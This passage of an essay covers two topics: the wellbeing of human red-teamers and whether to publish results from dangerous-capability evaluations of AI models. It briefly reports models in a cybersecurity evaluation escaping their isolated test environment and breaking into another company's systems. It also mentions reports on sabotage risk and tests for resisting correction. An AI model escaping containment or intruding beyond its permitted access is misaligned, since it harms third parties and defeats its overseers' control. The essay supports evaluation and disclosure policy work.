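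That could be a particular problem for red-teamers. A moderator may not know what a blurred image shows, but a red-teamer has just asked the model for it. None of these experiments tested red-teamers, though, or followed people long enough to detect a lasting illness. In the second Lewitzka study, participants chose their own format, so its effect can't be separated from differences between the people who chose each one. The 14% who chose blurring and the 16% who chose grayscale may have been the people the images upset most.

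Other barriers have had less testing. *Exploring Intervention Techniques to Alleviate Negative Emotions* compared six techniques for people who moderate video and found that turning the footage into a cartoon and mixing in positive videos each significantly reduced negative emotions. Moderators have told researchers that disturbing videos affect them much more with the sound on, and some mute them for that reason. Muting is therefore an easy and plausible measure, but none of these experiments tested it.

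Workers' preferences vary. In the survey by Zhang and colleagues, the highest-rated tools were controls for the speed of video and audio, at 4.1 out of 5. People who worked longer without a break rated blurring and face-blocking more useful. But 24 of the 67 respondents could turn video off and never did. One interviewee needed black-and-white images, while another had to see everything unfiltered to understand the context. Employers should therefore offer these tools and let each tester adjust them, but the evidence does not support assigning more hours because the images are blurred.

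### Rotation, time limits and opt-outs

A time limit is the obvious way to reduce a tester's exposure, but none of the studies discussed here compared one limit with another. The support for limits is indirect and comes from surveys of content workers, which linked heavier exposure to worse sleep and more distress.

Rotation spreads the same amount of disturbing material across more people, so each person sees less. This helps if the tenth hour of exposure in a week does more damage than the first. If most of the damage comes from having any exposure at all, rotation harms more people for little gain. The surveys of moderators are compatible with either pattern, so the safest compromise is to rotate the work only among people who have agreed to do it.

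Pendse and colleagues recommend another kind of rotation, in which each red-teamer works on varied projects. The idea comes from research on social workers, who can tire of caring when all their cases are alike, and it is untested on red-teamers.

Breaks alone may not be enough. *Awe Versus Aww* tested adding pictures of baby animals or beautiful landscapes to breaks while more than 300 experienced content moderators judged 200 invented text posts. The pictures helped little. Longer-serving moderators had stronger negative experiences, and the researchers concluded that accumulated negative emotion probably cancelled most of the benefit. This is a reason to limit total exposure as well as the length of each session.

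Limits on hours also fail if the quota stays the same, because testers then have to work faster. Several workers told Zhang and colleagues they felt pressure to work long hours because their employers measured time or volume. They preferred measures that also accounted for how severe the material was. One said attending a career event would cut into the production hours their employer judged them by.

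Employers can build opt-outs into hiring. One interviewee suggested asking new workers what they are comfortable with and offering other assignments. As with any consent, workers have to be able to opt out without penalty, and employers need to offer the choice again later.

### De-roling, debriefing and counseling

Actors use de-roling routines to leave a character behind, and they debrief by talking with others about how the role felt. Pendse and colleagues suggest both for red-teamers, along with practices from other jobs in which people deal with trauma.

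| Practice | Borrowed from | How a red-teamer might use it | Evidence for red-teamers |
|---|---|---|---|
| De-roling | Actors | Think of the persona as a separate person; keep a different computer account for attacks and log out of it afterward | Untested |
| Group debriefing | Actors | Discuss how it felt when an attack succeeded, as well as how it worked | Untested |
| Finding meaning in the work | Trauma therapists | See each test as part of a wider effort to protect people | Untested |
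| Personal warning signs | War photographers | Write down how stress usually changes one's behavior, emotions, outlook and body, and cut back when those signs appear | Untested |
| Rituals before and after | Journalists who handle traumatic footage | Imagine putting on a raincoat before opening the file | Untested |
| Peer support | Content moderators | Talk to a paid colleague who has done the same work | Untested, but moderators who talk to colleagues are less distressed |

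These practices require few resources, and most seem unlikely to do harm. Debriefing needs some care, because a tester who describes an image in detail exposes everyone else in the room to it. One worker in the AURA study compared seeking comfort from family to giving them "second-hand smoke". A group can talk about shame or disgust without describing the material that caused it.

Evidence on counseling comes from moderators and is mixed. Pendse and colleagues report that distress was lower where mental-health services were available, but that using the services was not significantly linked to lower distress. The second finding doesn't prove that counseling fails, because the most distressed moderators have the most reason to seek it.

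Some moderators avoid counselors because they fear that their employer will hear about it, or that the material will traumatize the counselor. Pendse and colleagues therefore recommend counselors who are clearly separate from the company, and exercises such as journaling for people who don't want to talk. One worker found sessions "a waste" because the service's rules didn't let them discuss problems from outside work. Another described group therapy as "a really nice space" because colleagues were going through the same things.

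### The unused therapist at DEF CON

The 2023 DEF CON event is the best-known case of testers being offered support that nobody used. Mislove (2023), in the White House post *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks*, calls it the first public red-teaming assessment of its kind. AI Village's *Generative Red Team Recap*, by the group's founder, Sven Cattell, reports that at a trial run, an open-source model answered the prompt "My kids are 3, 5, and 6" with a detailed story about a child kidnapping. The organizers avoided subjects that commonly upset people and had a therapist on call. About 2,200 people took part. "No one even asked," Cattell writes, and he doubts that text from commercial chatbots is a concern.

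He may be right about this event. The organizers had dropped image generators from the plan because they thought images affect people more than text does. According to a participant's account on Malware News, each session lasted 50 minutes. In terms of the hierarchy of controls, the organizers had replaced the hazard and limited exposure before anyone could need a therapist. The event is therefore weak evidence about how testing affects someone who plays a child abuser every week.

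The lack of requests is also weak evidence that nobody was distressed. If the event upset 2% of the participants, or 44 people, and each had a 1 in 100 chance of asking a stranger for therapy at a hacker convention, the chance that nobody would ask is about 64% (0.99 to the power of 44). Even if each had a 1 in 20 chance of asking, nobody would ask about 10% of the time. These rates are invented, but they show that a real problem could easily have produced no requests. The count also would not have included anyone whose nightmares began a week later. An anonymous questionnaire on the day and another a month later would have provided much better evidence.

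### What AURA recommends and what developers offer

AURA is the most complete set of proposals for this workforce. Zhang and colleagues built the framework from their survey and interviews, and it has eight recommendations in four areas.

| Area | Recommendations | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Recruitment | Tell applicants about the psychological effects; train people when they start and throughout the job | Describe the material in the job advertisement |
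| Tools | Let workers adjust tools to their own sensitivity; keep improving the tools with their feedback | Show one image at a time |
| Wellness | Offer flexible support; help colleagues form strong ties | Pay for an optional monthly team lunch |
| Retention | Show workers the good their work does; create clear career paths | Send a weekly summary of what the team achieved |

Workers in the two workshops broadly supported the framework but worried about how employers would carry it out. One feared that flexible support would leave workers to create it themselves. Others said they had no time during the workday to develop new skills, so Zhang and colleagues added that employers should set aside time for this at least monthly.

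Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that no organization had tested the recommendations in practice. Most of the eight also belong to the lower levels of the hierarchy. Team lunches may be welcome, but they would not make up for reading about abuse forty hours a week. Adjustable tools can shield workers, but none of the recommendations is for employers to run fewer disturbing tests.

The large developers' stated commitments are similar. According to Pendse and colleagues, OpenAI's account of its external red-teaming stresses mental-health resources, fair pay and informed consent. Gillespie and colleagues report that Anthropic consulted online safety specialists when it designed protections for its early crowdworkers, and that Microsoft's guide to red-teaming calls the work "mentally taxing". They draw on documents from all three companies to list possible measures: content warnings, opt-outs,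 breaks, mood monitoring and a choice of topics. They cite the documents together, so the list doesn't show that any one company offers all five.

These are also descriptions of policy and don't show how many testers receive the support or whether it helps. Everyone in the AURA survey had access to professional support, but nearly all were full-time employees or contractors. One interviewee said well-being sessions "are not for vendors", so a developer could keep its promise to its own staff while the people who do most of its rating get no support.

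### A plan for a team of ten

A company with ten salaried red-teamers could combine these measures as follows. The numbers are illustrative, because nobody has established a safe number of hours.

Suppose the company's tests would require 120 hours a week of attacking a chatbot and reading severe material. Attack software and a grader handle the clear cases, including the vile ones, which saves 60 hours. Ending each test once it has enough examples saves another 12. The remaining 48 hours are split among eight people at six hours each, while two others have the week off from severe material. By taking turns, everyone gets one week off in five. Six hours is less than half the typical weekly exposure that red-teamers reported to Zhang and colleagues.

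| Part of the plan | Illustrative rule | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Two 45-minute sessions a day, four days a week | Longer exposure goes with worse sleep, but no limit has been tested |
| Personas | Nobody plays the same persona two weeks in a row | Untested |
| Opt-outs | Anyone can refuse a topic without giving a reason or losing pay | Reasonable, but untested |
| Images and video | Files open blurred and muted, and the tester can change both settings | Adjustable blur preserves accuracy, but its benefit for mood is doubtful |
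| De-roling | 15 minutes at the end of each testing day | Borrowed from actors; untested |
| Debriefing | 30 minutes a week for the whole team | Borrowed from actors; untested |
| Checks | A confidential questionnaire on sleep, intrusive memories and guilt before starting, every month, and three months after leaving | Detects harm but does not prevent it |

De-roling and debriefing would take about 13 of the team's 400 weekly hours, or 3%. Keeping to the limit when the team is short of people is harder. If two testers withdraw and two of the remaining eight are still off each week, the other six can cover only 36 hours. The manager then has to cut 12 hours of tests, delay the release or find more testers, without raising the limit.

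The plan also needs rules for stopping:

- Any tester can end a session at once.
- A tester who has intrusive memories on three days in a week, or sleeps badly for two weeks, leaves severe material for at least two weeks on full pay.
- If two of the ten reach that point in the same month, the whole team stops the type of test involved until the manager has changed it.
- If a model produces what may be an image of child sexual abuse, the tester stops, makes no copy and calls the company's lawyer.

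Gillespie and colleagues object that monthly questions about guilt and sleep could easily become another form of surveillance, and that severe results could increase an employer's legal liability. A manager might use the answers to decide whom to promote or dismiss, and testers who suspect this will say they are fine. Removing names would not solve the problem in a team of ten, where colleagues could probably guess who had reported nightmares.

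The plan can reduce this risk by separating records of the work from records of the person. The company needs to know how many hours testers spent on severe material, but not how well they slept. An outside clinician should hold the questionnaires and tell the manager only that someone needs to come off the rota or that a type of test needs to stop. Two people are off every week, so an absence would not immediately reveal who is unwell. Testers should be able to see their own exposure records, and managers should not use those records to judge performance.

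The risk of liability is a poor reason not to ask testers about their health, because a company that didn't ask would still be responsible for harm it could have foreseen, and would lose the chance to act before a tester became seriously ill. The privacy problem is harder to solve, because the company pays the clinician and the testers know it. Testers would be more likely to answer honestly if they could choose the clinician and replace one they didn't trust.

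## Whether publishing dangerous-capability results can cause harm

A company could protect all its testers and still endanger people outside the company by publishing what the testers found, because criminals as well as regulators can read the report. But if the company keeps the findings secret, regulators and possible victims will be less prepared.

In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk from spreading true information that "may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". A report that wrongly calls a model safe can also do damage, but it is not an information hazard because it is false. Bostrom catalogues the ways true information can hurt people but does not try to estimate how common or serious they are, so calling a report an information hazard doesn't settle whether to publish it.

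Three of Nick Bostrom's categories of information hazard matter most here. A data hazard comes from specifics, such as the blueprint for a bomb. An idea hazard comes from a general idea that a well-prepared reader could develop without further help, and sometimes just learning that something is possible is enough. An attention hazard comes from pointing people toward something already public. Someone who wants to do harm has many options, and a report that names the most promising one makes it easier to choose.

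### What each part of a report gives away

An evaluation report can contain several kinds of information, and they carry different risks.

| Part of the report | What an attacker could gain | Main kind of hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Bare result, such as "the model passed our danger threshold" | A reason to try this kind of attack | Idea or attention |
| Scores for each model and type of task | A guide to which model helps most, and with what | Attention |
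| Test questions and answers | Material for training another model | Data |
| Elicitation methods (the prompts, tools or extra training that brought out the ability) | A way to get the same help from a similar model | Data |
| Full transcripts | Possibly the dangerous answer itself, along with the method | Data |

Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, who wrote *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), work at AI developers, including Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and at universities and research institutes. They strongly favor testing for dangerous capabilities, but warn that even a result published without details could encourage governments to invest in new weapons or cyberattacks. They repeat an observation that, of all the secrets behind the first atomic weapons, none was worth more than the simple fact that someone could build one.

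Shevlane and colleagues advise particular caution with elicitation methods that took creativity, expert knowledge or long experimentation to develop, because an attacker would find those hardest to reproduce. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) treats some research on how to assess dangerous capabilities as an area of mutual interest, but warns that methods for drawing out more of them could be sensitive to share. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) notes that complete transcripts help evaluators verify a developer's results but might also reveal hazardous information.

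Running a test can also cause harm before anything is published. According to CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that models in one of its cybersecurity evaluations had escaped their isolated test environment and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. Better containment might have protected Hugging Face, but withholding the evaluation report would not have.

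### The argument for withholding

Opponents of sharing have mostly not laid out their arguments explicitly, according to *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*. A complete argument for withholding a finding needs four premises:

1. The report tells attackers something they don't already know.
2. They can use it.
3. Not knowing it was what held them back.
4. Defenders gain less from the report than attackers do.

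Most of the reasoning behind these premises comes from *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020), which examines when publishing AI research increases misuse and when it reduces it. The paper deliberately leaves out benefits unrelated to security, such as scientific progress and public oversight of research. Those benefits could still make publication worthwhile even if all four premises are true.

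None of the works discussed here documents an attack that relied on a published AI evaluation. This is only slightly reassuring, because attackers have no reason to disclose their sources, and investigators would struggle to show that an attacker learned a technique from a report rather than an online forum. The case for withholding results therefore rests on reasoning and on precedents from other fields.

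### What attackers already know

AI researchers argued over the first premise in 2019, when OpenAI held back the largest versions of its text generator GPT-2 because people might use it to mass-produce fake news and fake reviews. Critics said malicious groups could easily build their own. Two master's students at Brown University made the point by replicating the model and publishing it.

Shevlane and Dafoe reply that critics tend to think of the most capable attackers, such as a state with its own AI researchers. Publication makes little difference to these attackers, who could discover the same thing alone, or to people who couldn't understand it. It most helps attackers in what Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to apply a finding but not to make it. Publishing code widens that zone to include less skilled people, and publishing a trained model helps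 people who couldn't afford to train one.

They also reject the excuse that someone else will soon publish the same thing, because if every researcher reasoned that way, all would publish. They argue that researchers should instead ask what rule they would want the whole field to follow.

If anyone can use a chatbot, attackers learn little from a result published without the method, because they can open an account and test the chatbot themselves. They learn much more from a jailbreak that took experts weeks to develop. If the model is unreleased, the result may be new to everyone, but outsiders can't yet use the model.

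Drawing attention to a danger can cause harm even when the facts are already public. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018) report in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* that American concern about bioterrorism prompted Al-Qaeda to start its own program. They cite another author for this claim and discuss it only briefly. If the claim is right, Al-Qaeda was responding to visible alarm rather than to a technical paper. An evaluator who publishes only a threshold statement, but announces it as proof that chatbots can now help terrorists, could have the same effect.

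### Whether attackers can use it

Some findings can be used directly. A person with few skills can run attack code that someone else wrote, and Lewis and colleagues note that a single individual could exploit a flaw in banking software. Almost no one but a state could build a nuclear weapon, even with perfect knowledge. Biological weapons are somewhere in between, and would-be makers may lack money, equipment or practical skill.

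How long a published method for misusing a model keeps working also depends on how people access the model. If a company runs a chatbot on its own servers, it can block a published jailbreak, which may stop working within days. If the company has released the model for anyone to download, it can't recall the copies, so the method may work indefinitely.

It can also be hard to tell whether someone could use a finding to cause harm. Lewis and colleagues compare a weapon to a puzzle with several pieces. A report that supplies one piece is less dangerous if many others are missing, and most dangerous if it supplies the hardest one. The hardest piece may be practical skill with a technique rather than a result that evaluators would recognize as sensitive.

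### A trial of what holds novices back

The third premise is the easiest to test by experiment. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether chatbots help beginners do risky kinds of laboratory work. Over eight weeks, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience had 39 four-hour sessions to work alone on five tasks that together model how to make a virus from a known genetic sequence.

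All participants could use the internet. A random half could also use the leading chatbots of mid-2025, with the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions switched off. The main outcome was completing the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with chatbots completed them (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%), a difference that could easily be chance (P = 0.759). Experts and skilled forecasters had expected 27% and 12%.

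| Result | With chatbots | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Completed the task of growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Completed the cell task, among people who attended nearly every session | 79.7% | 62.5% |

Only the last of these differences was statistically significant. The chatbot group also finished the cell task about six days sooner and tended to get further through the steps of the other tasks. In an analysis they had not planned, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks and estimated that chatbots raised success on a typical task about 1.4-fold, with a plausible range from a reduction of a quarter to a 2.6-fold increase.

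So few people finished the core tasks that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It therefore does not rule out that chatbots helped, but it does suggest that information was not the main thing these beginners lacked. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single chatbot, perhaps because people learn laboratory technique better by watching it than by reading about it.

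Hong and colleagues varied access to chatbots, not to evaluation reports, so their trial is only indirect evidence about publication. A person who learns a working jailbreak from a report gets roughly what the chatbot group had, a model that answers without its filters. The result implies that such a report would have enabled few beginners to make a virus in 2025.

Publishing good elicitation methods might do more harm. Many participants struggled to get accurate answers, and 40% of the chatbot group never uploaded a picture for the model to analyze. An evaluator's prompts and tools could supply the skill these people lacked. A trained biologist who already has that skill, along with good laboratory technique, falls in the Goldilocks zone, but the trial excluded people with more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience.

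The models in the trial are also old. The newest, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, reached participants only in the last weeks, and developers have released much stronger models since. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate. The result also doesn't apply to cyberattacks, because an attacker needs no laboratory and a chatbot that can write the code removes much of the practical work.

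### Whether defenders gain less

People who find flaws in ordinary software usually publish them after warning the manufacturer, and Shevlane and Dafoe think this often improves security. Manufacturers can fix most flaws within weeks and send the fix to every user automatically. Attackers could also have found many of the flaws themselves.

AI misuse is often harder to fix than a software flaw because it exploits ordinary human habits. Shevlane and Dafoe cite criminals who used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the phone. People recognize one another by voice, and no software update can change that. A program that detects fake voices might help, but it would have to monitor everyone's calls and would sometimes flag real people. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research reduces security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing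 software flaws does.

Their conclusion concerns AI research in general, and evaluations vary. A jailbreak of a chatbot that runs on a company's servers is much like a software flaw, since the company can block it for everyone at once. But the company can also do that after a private warning, so publication helps mainly by pressuring a company that ignores the warning and by alerting other developers whose models have the same weakness.

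In cybersecurity, a person who finds a flaw often warns the manufacturer and sets a deadline after which they will publish it. The U.S. cybersecurity agency may publish a flaw after 45 days even if it hasn't been repaired. In *Five Things Not to Do When Discovering a Biosecurity Vulnerability*, Millett (2024) argues that such a deadline may be wrong for a gap in the software that screens orders for synthetic DNA. If the gap lets someone obtain dangerous genes, the manufacturer may never be able to close it. Millett still wants people to report such gaps to those who need to know. The fourth premise is therefore strongest for biology and weakest for flaws that one company can fix.

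### The bird flu papers of 2011

Biologists have already argued over whether to publish dangerous results. In 2011 Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin each reported that they had modified the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as stand-ins for people. H5N1 had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it didn't spread from person to person. They submitted their papers to *Science* and *Nature*.

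U.S. officials sent the papers to the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB). Epstein (2025) explains in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* that the board had no legal power over publication and that the country had no general policy for such research. Late that year the board voted unanimously against publishing either paper in full, according to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*. It recommended that the journals print the findings but leave out the details needed to repeat the experiments.

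By then the general idea was public. Fouchier had announced his result at a conference, and the press had quoted his description of the virus as "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make", according to *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*. Redaction could still have kept the method secret, but anyone following the debate over redaction could learn which method was worth having. In January 2012 the two scientists and 37 colleagues agreed to pause this kind of research for 60 days, but the pause lasted about a year.

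The board changed its advice in March 2012, after the scientists had revised their papers and its members had seen new information, some of it not public. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote to publish Kawaoka's paper in full and a vote of 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's after further revision. The two sides disagreed about the facts:

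| Question about Fouchier's paper | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| Could someone misuse it soon? | No, the data were "not immediately enabling" | Yes, the data were "immediately and directly enabling" |
| Would it help defenders? | It could improve monitoring of wild viruses and preparation for a pandemic | Probably not soon, because monitoring was too slow to use it |

Michael Osterholm, one of the six, complained afterwards that the meeting's agenda "was not designed to promote a balanced reconsideration", CTV News reported. His complaint raises doubts about the process, but the members would probably have disagreed even under a better one. All 18 voting members had access to the same manuscript and experts, yet they could not agree on whether an attacker could use the manuscript. A small team of AI evaluators working to a release date may find it just as hard to agree about their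 own results.

The board's options were also poor. Both sides agreed that public-health officials in countries with H5N1 might need the details, and that nobody had a workable way to share them only with those officials. The majority feared that redaction would damage international cooperation. Six years later, Lewis and colleagues considered the arguments for and against publication largely unresolved.

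The precedent fits some AI findings better than others. Instructions for altering a virus remain usable indefinitely, as does a transcript in which a chatbot gives similar instructions. A jailbreak, however, may stop working after the model's next update, so an evaluator can often prevent harm by delaying publication.

### The spur to competing developers

Some readers could cause harm without wanting to attack anyone. Shevlane and colleagues worry that a developer that learns from a rival's results that it is falling behind will spend less time on safety to catch up. A model that is good at finding flaws in software is usually good at programming too, so a dangerous-capability score also reveals commercial information. Results from a model still in testing could reveal an upcoming launch and encourage competitors to rush.

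This concern is much weaker once a model is on sale, because rivals can then test it themselves and its developer has probably already advertised its abilities. Shevlane and colleagues suggest that developers tell one another promptly when a model behaves in unintended ways, but report dangerous capabilities only when a model passes a high threshold, and withhold the details until launch. They offer no example of a developer that cut its safety work because of a published evaluation. Ordinary product announcements may create most of the same pressure.

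### What secrecy costs

Outsiders can't check a claim of safety without seeing the evidence for it. *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims* argues that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic often report that their models score well on tests of biological and cyber capabilities, without explaining why those results mean the models are safe. It adds that the companies' tests don't reveal everything the models can do, and that the companies don't share enough for outsiders to tell how much the tests missed. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) found that companies rarely publish test results from both before and after adding safeguards. Readers need both to see whether a model is safe only because of a filter, since such a model becomes dangerous if the filter fails.

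A company could instead announce only that independent experts had reviewed its model. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the public would not learn from this what the experts found or whether the company fixed it. The paper notes that withholding findings also limits a company's legal and reputational risks. When a company cites security as its reason for silence, outsiders can't tell whether it is sincere or wants to avoid embarrassment.

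Publication can also warn people in time to prepare. In 2001, Australian researchers trying to control mouse populations found that a modified mousepox virus killed vaccinated mice, raising fears that someone could alter smallpox, a related virus, in the same way. Critics said the researchers should never have published. But Lewis and colleagues report that other experts thought the paper was valuable because it showed that vaccines alone might not be enough and prompted work on drugs against smallpox.

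Secrecy can make a danger look worse than it is. In 2013 researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins did not neutralize. They withheld its genetic sequence until someone could develop a treatment, which left fewer laboratories able to work on one. Other laboratories eventually received samples of the bacteria, and their results contradicted the claim that existing antitoxins didn't work. Sharing earlier, at least among specialists, might have ended the scare sooner.

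Trying to suppress a secret can also draw attention to it. Bostrom mentions *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir by a British intelligence officer that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it. Evaluators should therefore decide whether to withhold a method before they announce that it exists.

### Three versions of one report

Suppose an evaluator finds that a chatbot can help people carry out a certain kind of attack. She can publish a threshold statement ("the model exceeded our danger level"), aggregate scores or full transcripts. If she publishes nothing, one such attack will happen on average in the next year. One hundred hostile groups are interested in trying one. These numbers are invented to show how the four premises fit together.

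| | Threshold statement | Aggregate scores | Full transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups that learn something new | 5 | 10 | 50 |
| Groups that can also use it | 1 | 2 | 10 |
| Extra attacks, if this was all that held back 1 in 50 of those groups | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| Attacks that defenders prevent thanks to the report | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| **Net change in attacks** | **−0.02** | **−0.06** | **+0.05** |
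| **Net change if it held back only 1 in 200** | **−0.035** | **−0.09** | **−0.10** |

Under the first set of assumptions, publishing scores is the best choice, and publishing transcripts is worse than publishing nothing. Transcripts help defenders most, but they also give ten groups something usable. With a 1 in 50 chance of an attack from each group, the expected number of attacks is 0.2.

Changing the third premise can reverse the answer. If only 1 group in 200 was held back solely by missing information, and the rest also lacked skill, money or equipment, publishing transcripts becomes slightly better than publishing scores. The answer changes at about 1 in 160. Hong's trial supports a low figure for beginners in a laboratory, but it measured success at tasks rather than attacks, and it was far too small to distinguish 1 in 50 from 1 in 200.

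A change in the fourth premise could also reverse the answer, but only if it were large. At 1 in 50, publishing transcripts would be better than publishing scores only if transcripts helped defenders prevent more than 0.26 attacks, rather than the assumed 0.15. That might happen if many developers' models shared a flaw that each developer could fix quickly.

The evaluator doesn't know which set of assumptions is right. If she publishes transcripts when scores would have been better, the result is 0.11 more attacks, whereas the opposite mistake forgoes a reduction of only 0.01. She can also correct the opposite mistake later by releasing more, but she can't take transcripts back. Lewis and colleagues argue more generally that uncertainty about a hazard is usually a reason for caution.

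The table leaves out the value of holding developers to account, which is a reason to publish fuller reports. It also assumes everyone reads the same version. If the evaluator could show the transcripts privately to the developer and a few trusted reviewers, defenders might get much of the benefit without the 50 groups getting anything.

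## How evaluators decide what to publish

Evaluators can split a report between the public and a few trusted readers in several ways, most of which leave outsiders without something they would need to check the result.

### Publishing scores without the questions

The simplest method is to publish scores but not the questions and answers behind them. Zhang, Knight and colleagues did this after testing how much chatbots help beginners with computer-based biology problems, in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026). They recruited 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments and gave them up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Participants got about 5% of answers right with the internet alone and just over 17% with the leading chatbots of mid-2025. The paper describes this as "4.16 times more accurate", but that figure appears to be a ratio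 of odds, and accuracy was about three and a half times as high with the chatbots.

In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, beginners with chatbots did no better on the core tasks than beginners without them, so the help chatbots give with written answers may not carry over to practical work.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues acknowledge that their finding is an attention hazard, because readers learn from it that a chatbot can stand in for expertise. They published it because they thought hiding it would leave governments and biosecurity specialists unprepared, and they left out any operational detail. That seems reasonable, since the chatbots were already on sale. But even averages can be useful to criminals as well as regulators. For example, the paper reports that 89.6% of participants with chatbots gave no sign of difficulty in getting past the safeguards.

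Some of the test questions in this study were private, which matters because participants can find public ones online. A few participants found questions from two public tests this way, and the researchers stopped collecting data on one of those tests early.

Meta reduced the danger of a leak by writing questions about "proxy agents", organisms that resemble dangerous ones but can do less harm. Outside experts helped write these private questions for Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), and Meta published only the scores. On the single-answer questions, its programming model got 69.5% right, compared with 71 to 77% for three other models that anyone can download. This method assumes that a model's score on questions about the milder organisms predicts its score on questions about the dangerous ones, and readers can't test that assumption without the questions.

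### BioDisclose's two tiers

In *BioDisclose*, Zhu, Liu and Gu (2026) plan to release one version of their data to everyone and another to approved researchers. They sent 480 requests, based on 24 scenarios of biomedical misuse, to each of five chatbots and graded the answers by how much they disclosed. The share of answers with at least some technical detail ranged from 9.2% to 64%, depending on the chatbot. No chatbot gave a complete procedure in more than 6% of its answers.

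| Grade of answer | Planned public release |
|---|---|
| Refusal | Generally in full, after routine screening |
| General concepts | Generally in full, after routine screening |
| Technical detail | With names, quantities or steps removed where necessary |
| Complete procedure | Withheld |

The public tier also includes the grading rules, the analysis code and versions of the scenarios without sensitive details. Researchers who want the original requests or the most dangerous answers have to explain their purpose, how they will handle the data and where they work. They must also promise not to pass the material on or use it to make a model more capable, and they may receive only the part they need.

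Zhu and colleagues can release the grades separately from the answers. Anyone could then recalculate the percentages without reading a dangerous answer, but could not check whether each answer deserved its grade. The policy also does not specify who would judge requests for access.

The public tier still poses the same attention hazard as any detailed scores, because it shows which chatbot gave away the most and which style of request worked best.

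### Different versions for different readers

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving different recipients different information. Only governments would learn how a developer trains and deploys its models. Governments, other developers and independent specialists would receive test results, incident reports and descriptions of safeguards. A developer would get its rivals' information only if it contributed its own.

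These tiers depend more on the commercial value of the information than on its danger. Evidence that a model can explain how to obtain a dangerous pathogen would go to rival companies, while a list of the biology papers used in training would go only to governments. This is reasonable, because a rival with a similar model may urgently need the warning, and developers are unlikely to take part if they must reveal trade secrets. But every additional recipient could leak the information. Kolt and colleagues therefore want recipients to have strong information security and would let developers show the most sensitive findings to only some government agencies.

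Kolt and colleagues also suggest removing the developer's name from potentially damaging reports before rivals and specialists see them. Governments would still know the name. This would let a company share a dangerous flaw without embarrassment, although they admit that readers might guess which company it was.

### Waiting for a repair

In coordinated disclosure, researchers warn a manufacturer privately and publish after a repair or a deadline. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally allows 90 days for the repair. If the repair arrives in time, the team gives users another 30 days to install it before publishing the details. Since July 2025 it has also named the affected product within about a week of reporting a flaw, without giving technical details.

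AI researchers have borrowed this method of telling the developer first and publishing later. In 2023 Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and their colleagues discovered that ChatGPT, when asked to repeat one word forever, would print passages from its training data, some containing people's contact details. They told OpenAI on August 30 and published on November 28, 90 days later.

A deadline works less well when several companies' models share a flaw, because the evaluator has to warn every company and each warning could leak. The evaluator should also test the fix before publishing, since a developer may have blocked one wording of an attack while a slightly different one still works. When no fix is possible, as with some dangers in biology, the evaluator has to choose one of the other methods.

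### Five redactions in a risk report

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 links to a separate report on sabotage risk, the risk that the model acts on its own in ways that contribute to a catastrophe. The public version of the report has five redactions. Anthropic showed the full text to METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and METR reviewed two versions of it.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) considers whether Anthropic's stated reasons for its redactions were accurate and whether the redacted passages affected METR's disagreements with Anthropic. It also weighs the company's interests against the public's. Anthropic had attributed four of the five redactions to "intellectual property protection" and one to "public safety reasons". METR found that one of the four was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property,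 and thought that Anthropic could have published part of one passage with little downside. But it concluded that none of the five passages would have significantly improved the public's understanding of the risk.

This is good evidence that an outsider can check redactions without revealing what they hide. But Anthropic decided what METR could see, and METR did not assess whether Anthropic should have published other facts it shared privately. One of these was that an automated check had failed to run on 4% of Anthropic's training tasks. METR mentioned this in its review, but people who read only Anthropic's report would not have known that anything was missing, because no redaction marked the gap.

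In the report on its programming model, Meta says it also tested whether the model resists correction or seeks power, and found nothing concerning. It says it left out the results because the research was at too early a stage to interpret. That may be a sound scientific reason, but readers have to take Meta's word for it.

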